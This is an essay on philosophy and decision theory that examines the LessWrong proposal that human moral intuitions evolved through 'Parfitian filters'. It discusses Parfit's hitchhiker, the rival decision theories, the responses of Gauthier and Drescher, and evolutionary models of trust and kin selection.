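# The Parfitian filter: are moral intuitions evolved answers to Parfit's hitchhiker problem?

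## Parfit's hitchhiker and the dispute over paying after the rescue

In the LessWrong post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010), SilasBarta proposed that human moral intuitions evolved by natural selection because our ancestors faced situations like Parfit's hitchhiker, in which people receive a benefit only if they would pay for it afterwards.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about a traveller stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if the driver expects to be paid afterwards. Named after the British philosopher Derek Parfit, it belongs to decision theory, the study of rules for choosing acts based on an agent's wants and beliefs. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes its structure as a later sacrifice for an earlier gain. This order creates the problem, because the traveller is already safe when payment is due, and refusing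 to pay cannot undo the rescue.

### Two deserts

Parfit (1984) told the story in *Reasons and Persons* with less drama than his successors. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver there, a stranger. He promises the stranger a great reward for a lift home, though he can't pay until he gets there. He is transparent, meaning that he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also, in Parfit's phrase, "never self-denying", which means that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break the promise. The stranger knows it too and doesn't take him. The man spends the night in the desert but doesn't die. He would have got home if he had been someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

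Parfit thinks the man cannot simply decide to keep his word, even though he would gain a great deal by deciding. The man knows he will not pay once he is home, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He could make the decision only if he no longer expected to remain never self-denying.

Such a man need not be selfish. He may love his family and help his friends, and much of his happiness may come from theirs. But he is never willing to do what he believes will be worse for him on balance. Each of his acts is the best one open to him, and the harm comes from his disposition. Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. In the desert case, the theory is "indirectly self-defeating" for this man, because he would be better off if he sometimes acted against his interests.

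SilasBarta replaces the stranger with Omega, an imaginary predictor that appears in many LessWrong puzzles. You are lost in the desert and near death. Omega predicts perfectly what you will do, and it will save you only if it foresees that you will give it one cent from your bank account once you recover. SilasBarta adds in a footnote that nothing passes between you and Omega except knowledge of how you would behave, and that the price is absurdly low to trigger the relevant intuitions.

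Parfit's traveller promises to pay, so a reader who thinks he should pay may only be thinking that people should keep promises. In the Omega version nobody promises anything, and that difference matters more than the payment being only a cent. If you still feel that you ought to pay, honesty can't be the reason, though gratitude might be.

### Who pays, and by what reasoning

Arbital, a site of technical explanations, gives a clear numerical version of the problem in its entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying the tiny facial movements that reveal lying. The traveller will die without a lift, the fare is $1,000, and both men care only about themselves. We can suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000.

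Under causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what it would cause. Suppose that a traveller who follows the theory has somehow reached town. If he keeps his money, his outcome is worth $1,000,000, and if he pays, it is worth $999,000. He should therefore refuse, because paying now can't cause a rescue that has already happened. But he can work this out while he is still in the desert, so he can't honestly say that he will pay. Ekman can tell this from his face and drives off, leaving him to die.

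Evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen, does no better here. In town the traveller already knows he is safe, so paying would give him no further evidence of it.

Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it is in. Paying on reaching town is worth $999,000, while refusing is worth nothing, because a traveller with that policy never reaches town. An updateless agent therefore survives and pays, since arriving safely gives it no reason to recalculate. With Omega's price of one cent, the case for paying is even stronger.

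It is less obvious whether an agent who takes the rescue into account will pay. Agents who follow timeless decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, do take it into account, and they also pay. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) lists the hitchhiker among the problems that the theory solves, and according to Arbital, the timeless agent pays "even without the updateless feature".

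The reasoning starts from the idea that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every process that computes the same decision. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you see 56,088 on the Martian display, you know what the Venusian display shows. Neither machine affects the other, but they agree because they are doing the same multiplication. On this view, the driver's forecast and the traveller's later choice agree for a similar reason, since the driver works out the result of the reasoning that the traveller will go through in town.

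Yudkowsky's formula tells the agent to pick the act A that makes the following sum largest:

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of each (a number for how much the agent wants it), and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". To calculate the sum, the agent hypothetically sets the output of its own computation and works out how everything that depends on it would change. If the output is "refuse", the driver foresees the refusal and the traveller dies, which is worth nothing. If the output is "pay", the traveller gets home, which is worth $999,000.

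The timeless agent gets the same two figures as the updateless agent, although it knows it is already in town. It can still do the calculation because its being in town also depends on its output. If it held its arrival fixed and varied only what happens to the money, it would reach the causal theorist's answer. The theories differ over what to hold fixed when asking "what if I refused?" In a comment on orthonormal's *Decision Theories* (2012), Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, wrote that in both of the newer theories, what you decide is the logical fact that the program that is you gives a certain output, and the consequences of your decision are whatever follows from that fact.

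A causal agent who foresaw being stranded in the desert would commit himself in advance to paying, if he could. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, shows this with Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this family. A predictor sets out an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box holds a million dollars if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Causal theorists take both, since the prediction has already been made and their choice can't change what is inside. Yet before the prediction even they would irrevocably resolve to take one box if they could, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in. The same goes for the hitchhiker. If a pill could make him trustworthy, and he could take it before the driver arrived, causal decision theory would recommend taking it.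 Yudkowsky regards the need for such devices as "an expensive retreat to second-best" and a sign that something is wrong with the theory, but Parfit did not think that anything was wrong with it.

### A useful disposition and a rational act

On the Self-interest Theory, as Parfit reads it, the man in the desert would be rational to make himself trustworthy and irrational to pay once he got home. Parfit saw no contradiction in this and called it "rational irrationality". He illustrates it with a robbery, using a solution from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and may well kill the whole family anyway to be rid of witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its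 influence, such as begging the robber to go on torturing him, is irrational. So a motive can be worth acquiring, and worth keeping for a time, even though the acts it causes are irrational.

Causal theorists argue similarly about Newcomb's problem. According to a commenter on orthonormal's post, the philosopher James Joyce accepts that you might wish you were a different kind of agent, but holds that you should still take both boxes once they are in front of you.

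David Gauthier, the philosopher who tried in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to derive morality from self-interest, held that the traveller who pays after the rescue is acting rationally. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument. It is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because nothing else one could practically do brings as much utility in dealings with them. Once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. As Parfit (2001) puts it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier's theory requires us to maximise only with our dispositions, whereas the standard theory requires us to maximise with our acts. Both theories recommend becoming trustworthy, but on the standard theory the traveller who then pays is acting irrationally.

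In Parfit's counterexample, two transparent people are on a desert island. One turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and makes the other his slave by threatening to set off a bomb. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening such a person gains nothing. This works until the bomber, in a momentary lapse, demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up if he doesn't get it. The slave's disposition was useful to acquire, but acting on it now would kill him.

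According to Parfit, Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational even here. His principle at that time was that we may rationally act on any disposition we acquired in the reasonable belief that it would make our lives go better. He later added that we must still have reason to think the belief true, which makes it rational for the islander to hand over the coconut. Parfit replied with a version of the story in which ignoring threats had saved the islander's life some time ago. The disposition has then made his life go better, so under the amended principle it is again rational for him to ignore the threat and die. Parfit thinks Gauthier therefore needs a stricter principle, on which a disposition must benefit us at the time we act. But that would defeat Gauthier's defence of promise-keeping, because trustworthiness no longer benefits us when we can break a promise secretly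 and at a profit.

The last two principles have different implications for the hitchhiker. On the amended principle, it is rational for him to pay because his disposition saved his life. On the stricter one, paying is not rational because the disposition now costs him money and brings him nothing. Parfit allows that the backward-looking principle has "some appeal" for promises, where talk of commitment makes sense, but finds that it makes little sense for threats.

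Parfit also gives a shorter argument, which he credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had argued that the standard Self-interest Theory implies we should switch to his own theory, because we would do better if we believed it. But the two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what we should believe are no evidence for Gauthier's theory.

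This seems right, but it doesn't apply to someone who never starts from the standard theory, and Yudkowsky doesn't. The island case also resembles the desert case less than it appears to. If the driver predicts perfectly, the rescue depends on the hitchhiker's choice, so nobody who would refuse to pay ever reaches town. The fatal threat on the island comes from the threatener's lapse of memory, and would have come whatever the islander was going to do. An agent who could tell a lapse from a deliberate threat could pay the driver and still give up the coconut. An agent who couldn't tell them apart is in a worse position, because he has to refuse in both cases to keep a policy that protects him on every other day, and Parfit's objection keeps its force against him.

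The argument had reached LessWrong by mid-August 2010, when the philosopher Richard Chappell posted *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. He put Parfit's case to readers, many of whom agreed with Yudkowsky that "rational agents win". SilasBarta took the opposite side in a post about two weeks later, writing that it is "far too strict" to require that all our decisions cause a future benefit. In his view, if someone wants to pay Omega but can't name such a benefit, nothing is wrong with the desire. The person's mistake, if he is making one, is overlooking another kind of benefit.

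Parfit and Gauthier agree, however, that only a traveller who would pay gets home. The evolutionary part of SilasBarta's proposal depends mainly on this point, because a process that keeps whoever gets home will keep those who would pay, whether or not paying is rational.

### Drescher's two kinds of link

SilasBarta took his account of that other kind of benefit from chapter 7 of Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006). Usually an act is a means to a goal because it helps cause it, as drinking relieves thirst. SilasBarta abbreviates this causal means-end link as CaMEL. A subjunctive acausal means-end link, or SAMEL, holds when achieving the goal depends on what one would choose, though the choice doesn't cause it. "Subjunctive" refers to the grammar of such statements as: if I were to refuse, I would not have been rescued. Paying Omega is linked to survival only by a SAMEL.

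Drescher uses the distinction to separate selfish acts from self-interested ones. A selfish agent considers only causal links, while a self-interested agent also considers acausal ones. In this usage, a traveller who pays his cent is self-interested without being selfish, while one disposed to keep it is selfish and serves his own interests badly. Parfit had distinguished the two words differently. His self-interested man is not selfish, because he loves other people, but he would still never pay the driver. According to SilasBarta, Drescher also thinks that we tend to call acts "ethical" when the agent implicitly recognises acausal links, and "selfish" when the agent recognises only causal ones.

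Drescher also makes the link to evolution. In a passage that SilasBarta quotes, he observes that people can feel the pull of taking one box in Newcomb's problem even if they end up taking both, and can feel inclined to altruism even if they don't act on it. In each case, he argues, seeing a connection between the act and the goal moves us towards the act, as it does with any means to an end. He suspects that "natural selection favored machinery that correctly recognizes and acts on means-end relations", whether or not they are causal. People who don't recognize the connection as a means-end relation feel instead that others simply deserve good treatment or, when the impulse is to retaliate, bad treatment.

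Drescher offers this as speculation, and much of it depends on the word "correctly". A causal theorist will not accept that the one-box intuition exists because it is correct, since its correctness is what is in dispute. Parfit could accept a weaker version, in which selection favoured the inclination because those who had it did better, and whether acting on it is rational is a separate question. Drescher's version also suggests a general capacity for recognising acausal links, which should show itself even in a puzzle about boxes that no ancestor ever met. The weaker version needs only some particular inclinations, such as gratitude or a dislike of breaking one's word, each fitted to situations that did recur. SilasBarta built on Drescher's version.

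## SilasBarta's argument from thought experiments

Drescher only suspected that natural selection had favoured an ability to recognise acausal links. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta tried to say how this could have happened and what it would explain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some situations, like Parfit's hitchhiker, let through only people who would pay for a past benefit. SilasBarta calls them Parfitian filters.
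2. Our ancestors went through filters of this kind. Reproduction is one, because parents who won't look after their children at their own expense tend not to leave descendants.
3. Genes carry a rough copy of each parent's way of deciding into the next generation, so the minds that come through many filters are minds that pay.
4. Such a mind normally acts for the sake of future benefits, so it needs something else to move it to pay. It may put these acts in a category of their own, and they feel like things one should do.
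5. The acts we call moral are acts of this sort. They serve the agent's own interests, but only through acausal links (SAMELs).
6. So moral intuitions are what natural selection left behind when it put our ancestors through Parfitian filters.

The filter offers a mechanism for what Drescher suspected, and the fourth and fifth steps are meant to explain why people have a category called "morality". One commenter asked whether any of this was new to readers of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. SilasBarta answered that he was explaining why moral reasoning feels different from other reasoning, and showing that we needn't add separate terminal values such as honour and gratitude to people's utility functions.

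The feeling need not resemble the link that produced it. SilasBarta compared the feeling to sweetness. We evolved to like sweet things because they supply energy quickly, but we notice the taste, and a patient who gets the same energy through a drip tastes nothing. Similarly, someone who wants to repay a rescuer may feel only that the rescuer deserves it.

### Two choices of ice cream

SilasBarta uses two dilemmas to explain what belongs in the category. In Dilemma A, you choose a flavour of ice cream, which nobody regards as a moral question. In Dilemma B, eating your favourite flavour rather than your second favourite would shorten another person's life.

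Dilemma B differs from Dilemma A most obviously in that somebody else suffers, but SilasBarta points to a second difference. In Dilemma A, an agent can find the best choice by looking only at what each choice will cause. In Dilemma B, an ideal agent would notice that if it takes its favourite at someone else's expense, others in the same position will probably do the same, and probably already have, for the same reason. Some of those choices may affect the agent, so it may do worse by its own standards if it ignores this connection.

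The two dilemmas differ in both respects at once, so they can't show which difference makes the second one moral. Most people would think it wrong to eat the ice cream if it would shorten a dog's life, even though no dog will ever face a similar choice about them. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has an acausal link to getting the million, yet nobody thinks that a person who takes both boxes has behaved badly. So an acausal link to one's own benefit seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a moral choice. SilasBarta could answer that a feeling suited to dealings with people also extends to dogs, much as a taste for sugar extends to sweeteners. That might explain the dog case, but it wouldn't explain why nobody feels guilty about taking both boxes.

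In his conclusion he describes the category more loosely, as acts that lack a "self-serving, causal benefit". Sparing the dog fits this description, but so does any altruistic act. We don't need decision theory to see that morality often requires acts that don't benefit us.

### Two ways to explain the same act

The central part of the argument compares explanations in three cases. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two accomplices separately. The accomplices do best as a pair if both stay silent, but each can do better for himself by confessing. Yudkowsky had argued that real people wouldn't see the payoffs this way, because they care about their friend and don't want to betray him. SilasBarta had agreed, but he now thought that the payoffs might be right and that people might have a better way of deciding.

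| Act | Explained by what people want | Explained by how people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Paying Omega | 1a. The survivor values Omega's having the cent more than keeping it. | 1b. The survivor values only his own benefit, but can use only decision theories that get through the filter. |
| Caring for one's children | 2a. Parents value their children's welfare as well as their own. | 2b. Parents value only their own welfare, but can use only decision theories that survive natural selection. |
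| Not betraying a partner | 3a. Prisoners value their partner's welfare as well as their own. | 3b. Prisoners value only their own welfare, but can use only decision theories that survived past social and biological filters. |

SilasBarta prefers the second explanation each time. He told a commenter that parents do act out of love for their children, but that they behave just as they would if they valued only themselves and took account of acausal links.

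His reason is that the second explanation, 1b, assumes less. Under 1a, we have to suppose that the survivor wants Omega to have money for its own sake, which is an odd thing to want. Explanation 1b relies on a limit on which decision theories the survivor can use, but SilasBarta argues in a footnote that this isn't an extra assumption. Both explanations already assume that the survivor got through the filter, and the limit follows from that.

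But if we count that way, the extra value in 2a adds no complexity either. Natural selection removed parents who neglected their children, so we should expect the remaining ones to want their children to do well. If the consequences of natural selection do count as added complexity, then a defender of 2b has to describe a decision theory that leads parents to make large sacrifices for their own children and few for a stranger's. A defender of 2a puts the same information into the utility function, where its description is equally long.

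The second explanation, 2b, would have an advantage if one general rule covered all three cases. An agent that gave acausal links the same weight as causal ones might pay Omega, stay silent when its partner reasons the same way, and look after its children, without being especially fond of any of them. But when a commenter pressed him, SilasBarta granted that the general desire to act on such links "need not be (and probably isn't)" what moves people to care for their children. If parents have a separate mechanism for that, the general rule doesn't explain parental care, and 2b needs about as much detail as 2a.

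### What people's choices reveal

A commenter called Perplexed thought that ordinary utility maximisation could handle all three cases. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver can see that he means it, and he pays because breaking his word would bother him more than losing the money. Another commenter preferred to treat promises as a "side constraint", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a limit on how one may pursue one's goals. Perplexed replied that almost anyone would break a promise if the stakes were high enough, so keeping one must have only finite weight.

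The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz took a similar view in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish causal reasoner confesses. But suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence reduces their total from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever Twinky does. She then has no reason to confess, even under causal decision theory. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner who cares what happens to others.

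Perplexed also claimed that economists can measure such concerns by revealed preference. As Schwarz summarises the method, someone who would choose X when Y was available prefers X to Y, and if her choices are consistent enough, a utility function can represent them. SilasBarta objected that choices don't fix a unique utility function. Someone who reaches for an apple rather than an orange may prefer apples, or may like both equally and think the apple easier to get. Likewise, someone who pays Omega may value Omega, or may value only himself and think his survival depends on paying. Since nobody promises anything in SilasBarta's version, Perplexed would have to say that the survivor terminally values keeping "a promise that was never received". Perplexed found a case without a promise too unrealistic to consider.

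SilasBarta is right about any single choice, but such a choice fits 1a and 1b equally well, so it doesn't favour 1b. Perplexed's view has a similar weakness. Economists have puzzled over a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake, and so turns down a slice she would have taken if there had been a larger one. Schwarz notes that such apparent violations of utility theory disappear if we distinguish outcomes more finely, for instance by treating "taking the largest slice" as a separate outcome. But if we may always do this, any behaviour maximises some utility function, as one commenter in the thread complained.

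A wider range of choices would help distinguish 2a from 2b. One commenter imagined Nomega, another predictor, who wasn't in the desert and never rescued anyone. A person who likes giving money to predictors would pay Nomega too, while a person who pays because of the rescue would not. The commenter suggested that, by the same test, a parent who makes sacrifices although her own parents made none fits 2a better than 2b, and SilasBarta broadly agreed. Many people with neglectful parents look after their own children well. To explain this, 2b needs a decision theory that favours one's children whatever one's parents did, and it is hard to see how that differs from valuing them.

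### Which decision theory?

Much of the thread was an unrelated dispute about perceptual control theory, the theory that people act to keep their perceptions within tolerable limits and don't maximise anything. More relevantly, one commenter complained that SilasBarta never specified the decision theory that was supposed to get through the filters. SilasBarta replied that he meant any theory that gives weight to SAMELs. The commenter called this "borderline tautological", because a Parfitian filter by definition tends to remove theories that give them no weight.

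SilasBarta saw little point in specifying the traveller's motive, since the rescue depends only on what the traveller would do. The traveller might pay because he feels honour-bound or grateful, fears hellfire, or just likes giving money to beings like Omega. SilasBarta regarded it as a substantive claim, not a tautology, that a self-interested agent does best by counting acausal consequences as well as future ones, and that this matches what we call morality.

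This reply avoids the charge of tautology but weakens the case for 1b. A traveller who likes giving money to Omega fits the description in 1a, and he gets home too. So the filter can explain why the survivors pay, but it gives us no reason to think they are selfish people with an unusual decision theory.

Another commenter objected that no decision theory yet proposed would make purely selfish parents care for their children. But under such a theory, a mother might reason that she is alive because her parents cared for her, and that they decided in the same way she is deciding now, so if this way of deciding led to neglect, she would have died in infancy.

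*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a later theory in the same family, and Schwarz used reasoning of this form to object to it. As Schwarz explains it, an agent who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if the theory recommended one act or another. In his case "Procreation", a man wonders whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory he should have children. Schwarz concludes that the theory's followers have much worse lives in this case than causal reasoners.

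Procreation partly answers the commenter, because it shows how a selfish man could take on the burden of children for acausal reasons. But he doesn't consider the child's welfare. He would lose his reason to have children if he learned that his father had decided in some other way, whereas real parents don't stop caring for their children when they learn how their own parents made decisions.

In a reply to Schwarz, the commenter artifax argued that nobody could be in this position if father and son were certain to choose alike. Every man after the first has children because his father's choice matches his own. The first man has no such reason, so he stays childless and the others never exist. If the match is only probable, artifax thought, following the theory still makes a person more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant the probable version, and that he couldn't see how followers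 of the theory do better in it, even statistically.

Who does better depends on which people we compare. Suppose a childless life is worth 100, a miserable life with children 10, and not existing 0, and that father and son choose alike 99 times in 100. If the son treats the two choices as linked, having children is worth 9.9 to him (0.99 × 10) and staying childless is worth 1 (0.01 × 100). A causal reasoner with the same father stays childless and gets 100, but he exists only because his father reasoned differently. In families where sons reason as their fathers did, causal reasoners would soon die out. SilasBarta wants to know which minds survive natural selection, so for him the relevant comparison is between families, even if Schwarz is right about what is rational.

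The problem of the first ancestor is harder for SilasBarta. Some parent had to be the first to care for its young, and its own survival can't have depended on parental care. In the thread, he attributed such a case to a random change in psychology, after which later generations would act as if they recognised the acausal link. But whatever motivated the first parent could also motivate all the later ones, and the simplest candidate is a desire for the child to do well.

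### From explaining morality to grounding it

A LessWrong user called Tesseract independently reached the idea that ideally rational agents would adopt rules that make them ignore their goals in order to achieve those goals better, and posted it in January 2011 as "Deontological Decision Theory and The Solution to Morality". SilasBarta commented that the usual LessWrong view, that ethics is just part of what we value, left open why we class some of our values as ethics and whether we hold those values for their own sake or as means. He answered that ethical values are the ones where we intuitively rely on acausal consequences, and that we hold them as means. Tesseract replied that the post should have separated a strategy for ideal agents from an explanation of why actual people are moral.

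That distinction also matters for orthonormal's 2012 primer, which links to SilasBarta's post. In a footnote, orthonormal suggests that our moral rules have evolutionary origins, perhaps connected with theories like timeless and updateless decision theory. The main text goes further, suggesting that if we worked out what people would do under such a theory, given what they want, many basic moral rules might emerge, as cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Orthonormal calls this speculative, partly because nobody knew whether bargaining between agents using such a theory would end in a fair split or a buildup of threats.

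In a comment, orthonormal added that if the results matched our intuitions about what is right, they would provide "a legitimate reductionistic grounding of metaethics", meaning we could explain moral claims in terms of wants and decisions. If they didn't match, we would have to look for another grounding. Another commenter, TheOtherDave, suggested that we might instead have to stop taking our intuitions at face value, and orthonormal agreed. SilasBarta can't respond to a mismatch by doubting the intuitions, because they are what he is trying to explain. If they didn't match his theory's predictions, that would be evidence against it.

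## Evidence from evolutionary theory: would selection favour those who pay?

If moral intuitions came from Parfitian filters, people who paid for past benefits must once have left more descendants than people who didn't. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* compares natural selection to Omega and the inherited mind to the hitchhiker. Reaching the next generation corresponds to being rescued, and caring for one's children corresponds to paying. A mind faces the choice of whether to care for its children only if its ancestors chose to care for theirs.

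Some filters don't count as Parfitian. A commenter asked about ripe fruit, where animals that respond to the colour find food more easily and so do better than those that don't. SilasBarta answered that a self-interested animal could see the point of responding to the colour from the causal benefits alone, which it couldn't do in a Parfitian filter.

### Natural selection as Omega

The same commenter then broke the hitchhiker problem into five steps: Omega examines the agent, Omega offers a deal, the agent accepts, Omega helps the agent, and the agent pays Omega. Parenthood doesn't follow this pattern. Nobody examines the child first, because natural selection is a process, like supply and demand, rather than an agent. The parties also change, since children receive care from their parents but give it to their own children. The commenter contrasted this with someone who judges that a neighbour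 will share his meat and offers to watch the neighbour's children while he hunts. In that case, the same two people go through all five steps.

SilasBarta replied that only Omega's functional role matters. Several parties can fill that role together, and none of them has to be an agent, as long as the process lets through the minds Omega would have let through. He added that the hunter has an ordinary reason to share, because the hunter will want a babysitter again.

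I think the reply deals with the change of parties but not with the missing examination. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay dies in the desert. But someone born with a mutation that makes him indifferent to children has already received his parents' care by the time he neglects his own children. Selection removes his type a generation late, when his line ends. If we ask what is good for a parent's genes, the link between care and success is an ordinary causal one, because care now produces surviving copies later. It looks acausal only if we take the goal to be the parent's own survival.

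### The robot and its designer

The commenter Perplexed, who had defended ordinary utility maximisation, had a different complaint about Omega, which was that a choice made in town seemed to him to affect a prediction made in the desert. SilasBarta suggested that he try being Omega. Suppose someone gives you a program's source code, and you rescue the program only if you expect it to output "pay". The program still makes a choice, and you can predict it without anything travelling back in time.

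Perplexed wondered why nobody had told the story that way first, and offered a version he credited to another commenter, timtyler. A robot in the desert needs its battery charged. A motorist checks the model number, looks up the specifications online, and drives on because this model doesn't return favours. Perplexed thought the free decision in this story belonged to the designer, who might build in reciprocity next time. When someone suggested that the point was to explain to the robot why it wasn't being charged, he couldn't tell whether this was profound or absurd.

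The designer doesn't need an unusual decision theory to choose reciprocity, because including it in the published specifications will cause motorists to stop. Parfit and Yudkowsky would disagree about whether a robot has any reason to pay once it has been charged, but that doesn't affect which robots get charged.

In this version, natural selection looks more like the designer than like Omega. It shapes people's dispositions by keeping whatever worked, while other people try to detect those dispositions. How well payers do therefore depends on how well others can tell who would pay.

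### How good does the driver have to be?

SilasBarta claimed that paying would still be optimal if Omega were only 90% accurate, or 60%. We can check this with a simple model. Suppose a driver judges each traveller correctly with probability p, and takes those he thinks will pay. A rescue is worth V to the traveller and payment costs c, both counted in surviving offspring. A payer gets a lift with probability p, so his average result is p(V − c). A non-payer gets a lift only when the driver misjudges him, so his average result is (1 − p)V. Payers do better when:

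p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, or equivalently c/V < 2 − 1/p

If the rescue is worth V and the driver is 90% accurate, payers do better than non-payers when the fare is less than eight ninths of V. With a 60% accurate driver, the limit is one third of V. SilasBarta is therefore right about Omega's one cent. He would also be right about Arbital's $1,000 fare for a life worth $1,000,000, where the driver need only be slightly better than chance. But if the fare is half of V and the driver is 60% accurate, payers average 0.3V and non-payers 0.4V, so selection favours not paying.

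The model also assumes that the driver stops at all. Unlike Omega, a human driver cares whether the trip is worth making. Suppose only 10 of every 100 travellers would pay. A 60% accurate driver picks up 6 payers and 36 non-payers, so one passenger in seven pays him. If the trip costs him more than a seventh of the fare, he should leave everyone in the desert. A 90% accurate driver picks up 9 of each, so half his passengers pay. Payers could therefore have trouble getting established while they are rare, even if they would do well once common.

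Another commenter objected that evolution tends to produce arms races rather than stable outcomes, because whenever a new signal appears, some organism learns to fake it, and one that fools Omega without paying does better than one that pays. Suppose a mimic gets a lift with probability q and never pays. He averages qV, so he does better than the payer when q is greater than p(1 − c/V). If the driver recognises payers 90% of the time and the fare is a tenth of the value of the rescue, a mimic has to fool him more than 81% of the time. If the fare is half the value, the threshold falls to 45%. Low fares therefore protect payers, because a mimic who saves little by cheating has to be almost as convincing as a payer to do better.

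Another commenter remarked that parenthood has no Omega to fool, which seems right. This helps SilasBarta because a parent who only pretends to feed her young will soon lose them, so mimics can't undermine parental care. But it also weakens his argument, since parental care fits the hitchhiker problem badly. Dealings between strangers fit it much better, and mimicry is a serious threat in those dealings.

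### Honour and blushing

Perplexed thought that natural selection had left our decision theory roughly as economists describe it, but had adjusted our sense of honour (the dislike of breaking one's word), our body language (which makes us bad at lying) and our ability to read other people's body language. A driver can't be sure that a particular hitchhiker has a sense of honour, but if almost everyone has one, it is a reasonable bet.

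SilasBarta thought that even our finding it hard to lie was a result of Parfitian filtering. At any moment you might prefer to be able to lie, just as you might prefer to keep the cent, but people have treated you better because you can't. So the two of them agreed about much of what selection did, and disagreed mainly about how to describe the result.

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, developed an account like Perplexed's more than twenty years earlier. A blush can give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. In Frank's model, people's tastes emerge according to how well they help with problems that require people to commit to something that will look unattractive later, rather than being given in advance.

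Blushing helps only someone who also has a conscience. Parfit's traveller blushed too, but his blush revealed that he wouldn't pay, so it didn't help him.

Frank extended the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012) explains in the review *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that Frank sees emotions as commitment devices. Guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. If others can see that you have these emotions, they are more willing to trade with you and less willing to cheat you.

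Frank gives two reasons why evolution would use emotions for this. The first is that people give too much weight to the present. Someone who could calmly work out the long-run value of a good reputation wouldn't need guilt, but evolution builds on what is already there, and a feeling that opposes short-sighted impulses may have been easier to evolve than perfect foresight. The second is that emotions are hard to fake, so they are credible signals.

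Only the second answer involves a Parfitian filter. If guilt keeps me honest so that people will trade with me next year, honesty benefits me later, and a patient causal reasoner would be honest without guilt. The signal matters in the hitchhiker's case because he will never see the driver again.

This makes Collins's main doubt important. He thinks emotions seem easy to fake, and points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Perhaps cheats don't take over because people find them out and stop dealing with them, in which case reputation limits cheating more than signalling does. To the extent that this is true, we need Parfitian filters to explain less of our honesty.

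But Frank doesn't need the signal to be perfect. If everyone is honest, nobody bothers to check, so a cheat would do well. If nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people have a strong reason to find each other and trade among themselves. Selection can therefore maintain a mixture of honest people and cheats. This result is weaker than SilasBarta's summary suggests, because a filter that worked like Omega would leave only payers.

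### Flowers and bees

Perplexed also offered SilasBarta a better parable than the desert. You are a flower in a field of red flowers, and a bee lands on you looking for nectar. She delivers her pollen before she finds out whether you have any. Nectar takes resources to make, so why give it to her? Perplexed answered that the other red flowers are your siblings, and if your genes make you cheat the bee, theirs make them cheat her too. The bee finds a few red flowers empty and moves to the white flowers in the next field, so next year there are no red flowers.

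When someone asked whether this was just group selection, the idea that traits spread because they help whole groups, Perplexed said he would rather call it kin selection. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the theory in 1964. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a helpful act when:

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the helper's genes. For full siblings r is ½. Suppose that a flower that makes nectar produces one fewer seed, but keeps the bee in the field, which gives the neighbouring flowers three extra seeds between them. If the neighbours are full siblings, rb is 1.5, which is more than c = 1, so selection favours making nectar. If they are half-siblings, rb is 0.75, so selection favours withholding it.

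The rule works because relatives tend to make the same choice. Suppose individuals meet in pairs, and each can give its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Helpers don't necessarily do well by helping, but they are more likely to have partners who help. On average a helper does better than a non-helper by

b × [P(partner helps | I help) − P(partner helps | I don't)] − c

The difference in brackets measures assortment, the tendency of individuals to interact with their own type more often than they would by chance. Among relatives it equals r, which gives Hamilton's rule. An agent would do the same calculation if it believed that its choice had a probability r of settling its partner's choice and otherwise made no difference to it. SilasBarta made this point about people who face thousands of Prisoner's Dilemmas against partners somewhat like themselves. If you think you should always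 defect, you will find that more of your partners defected, though you didn't cause them to.

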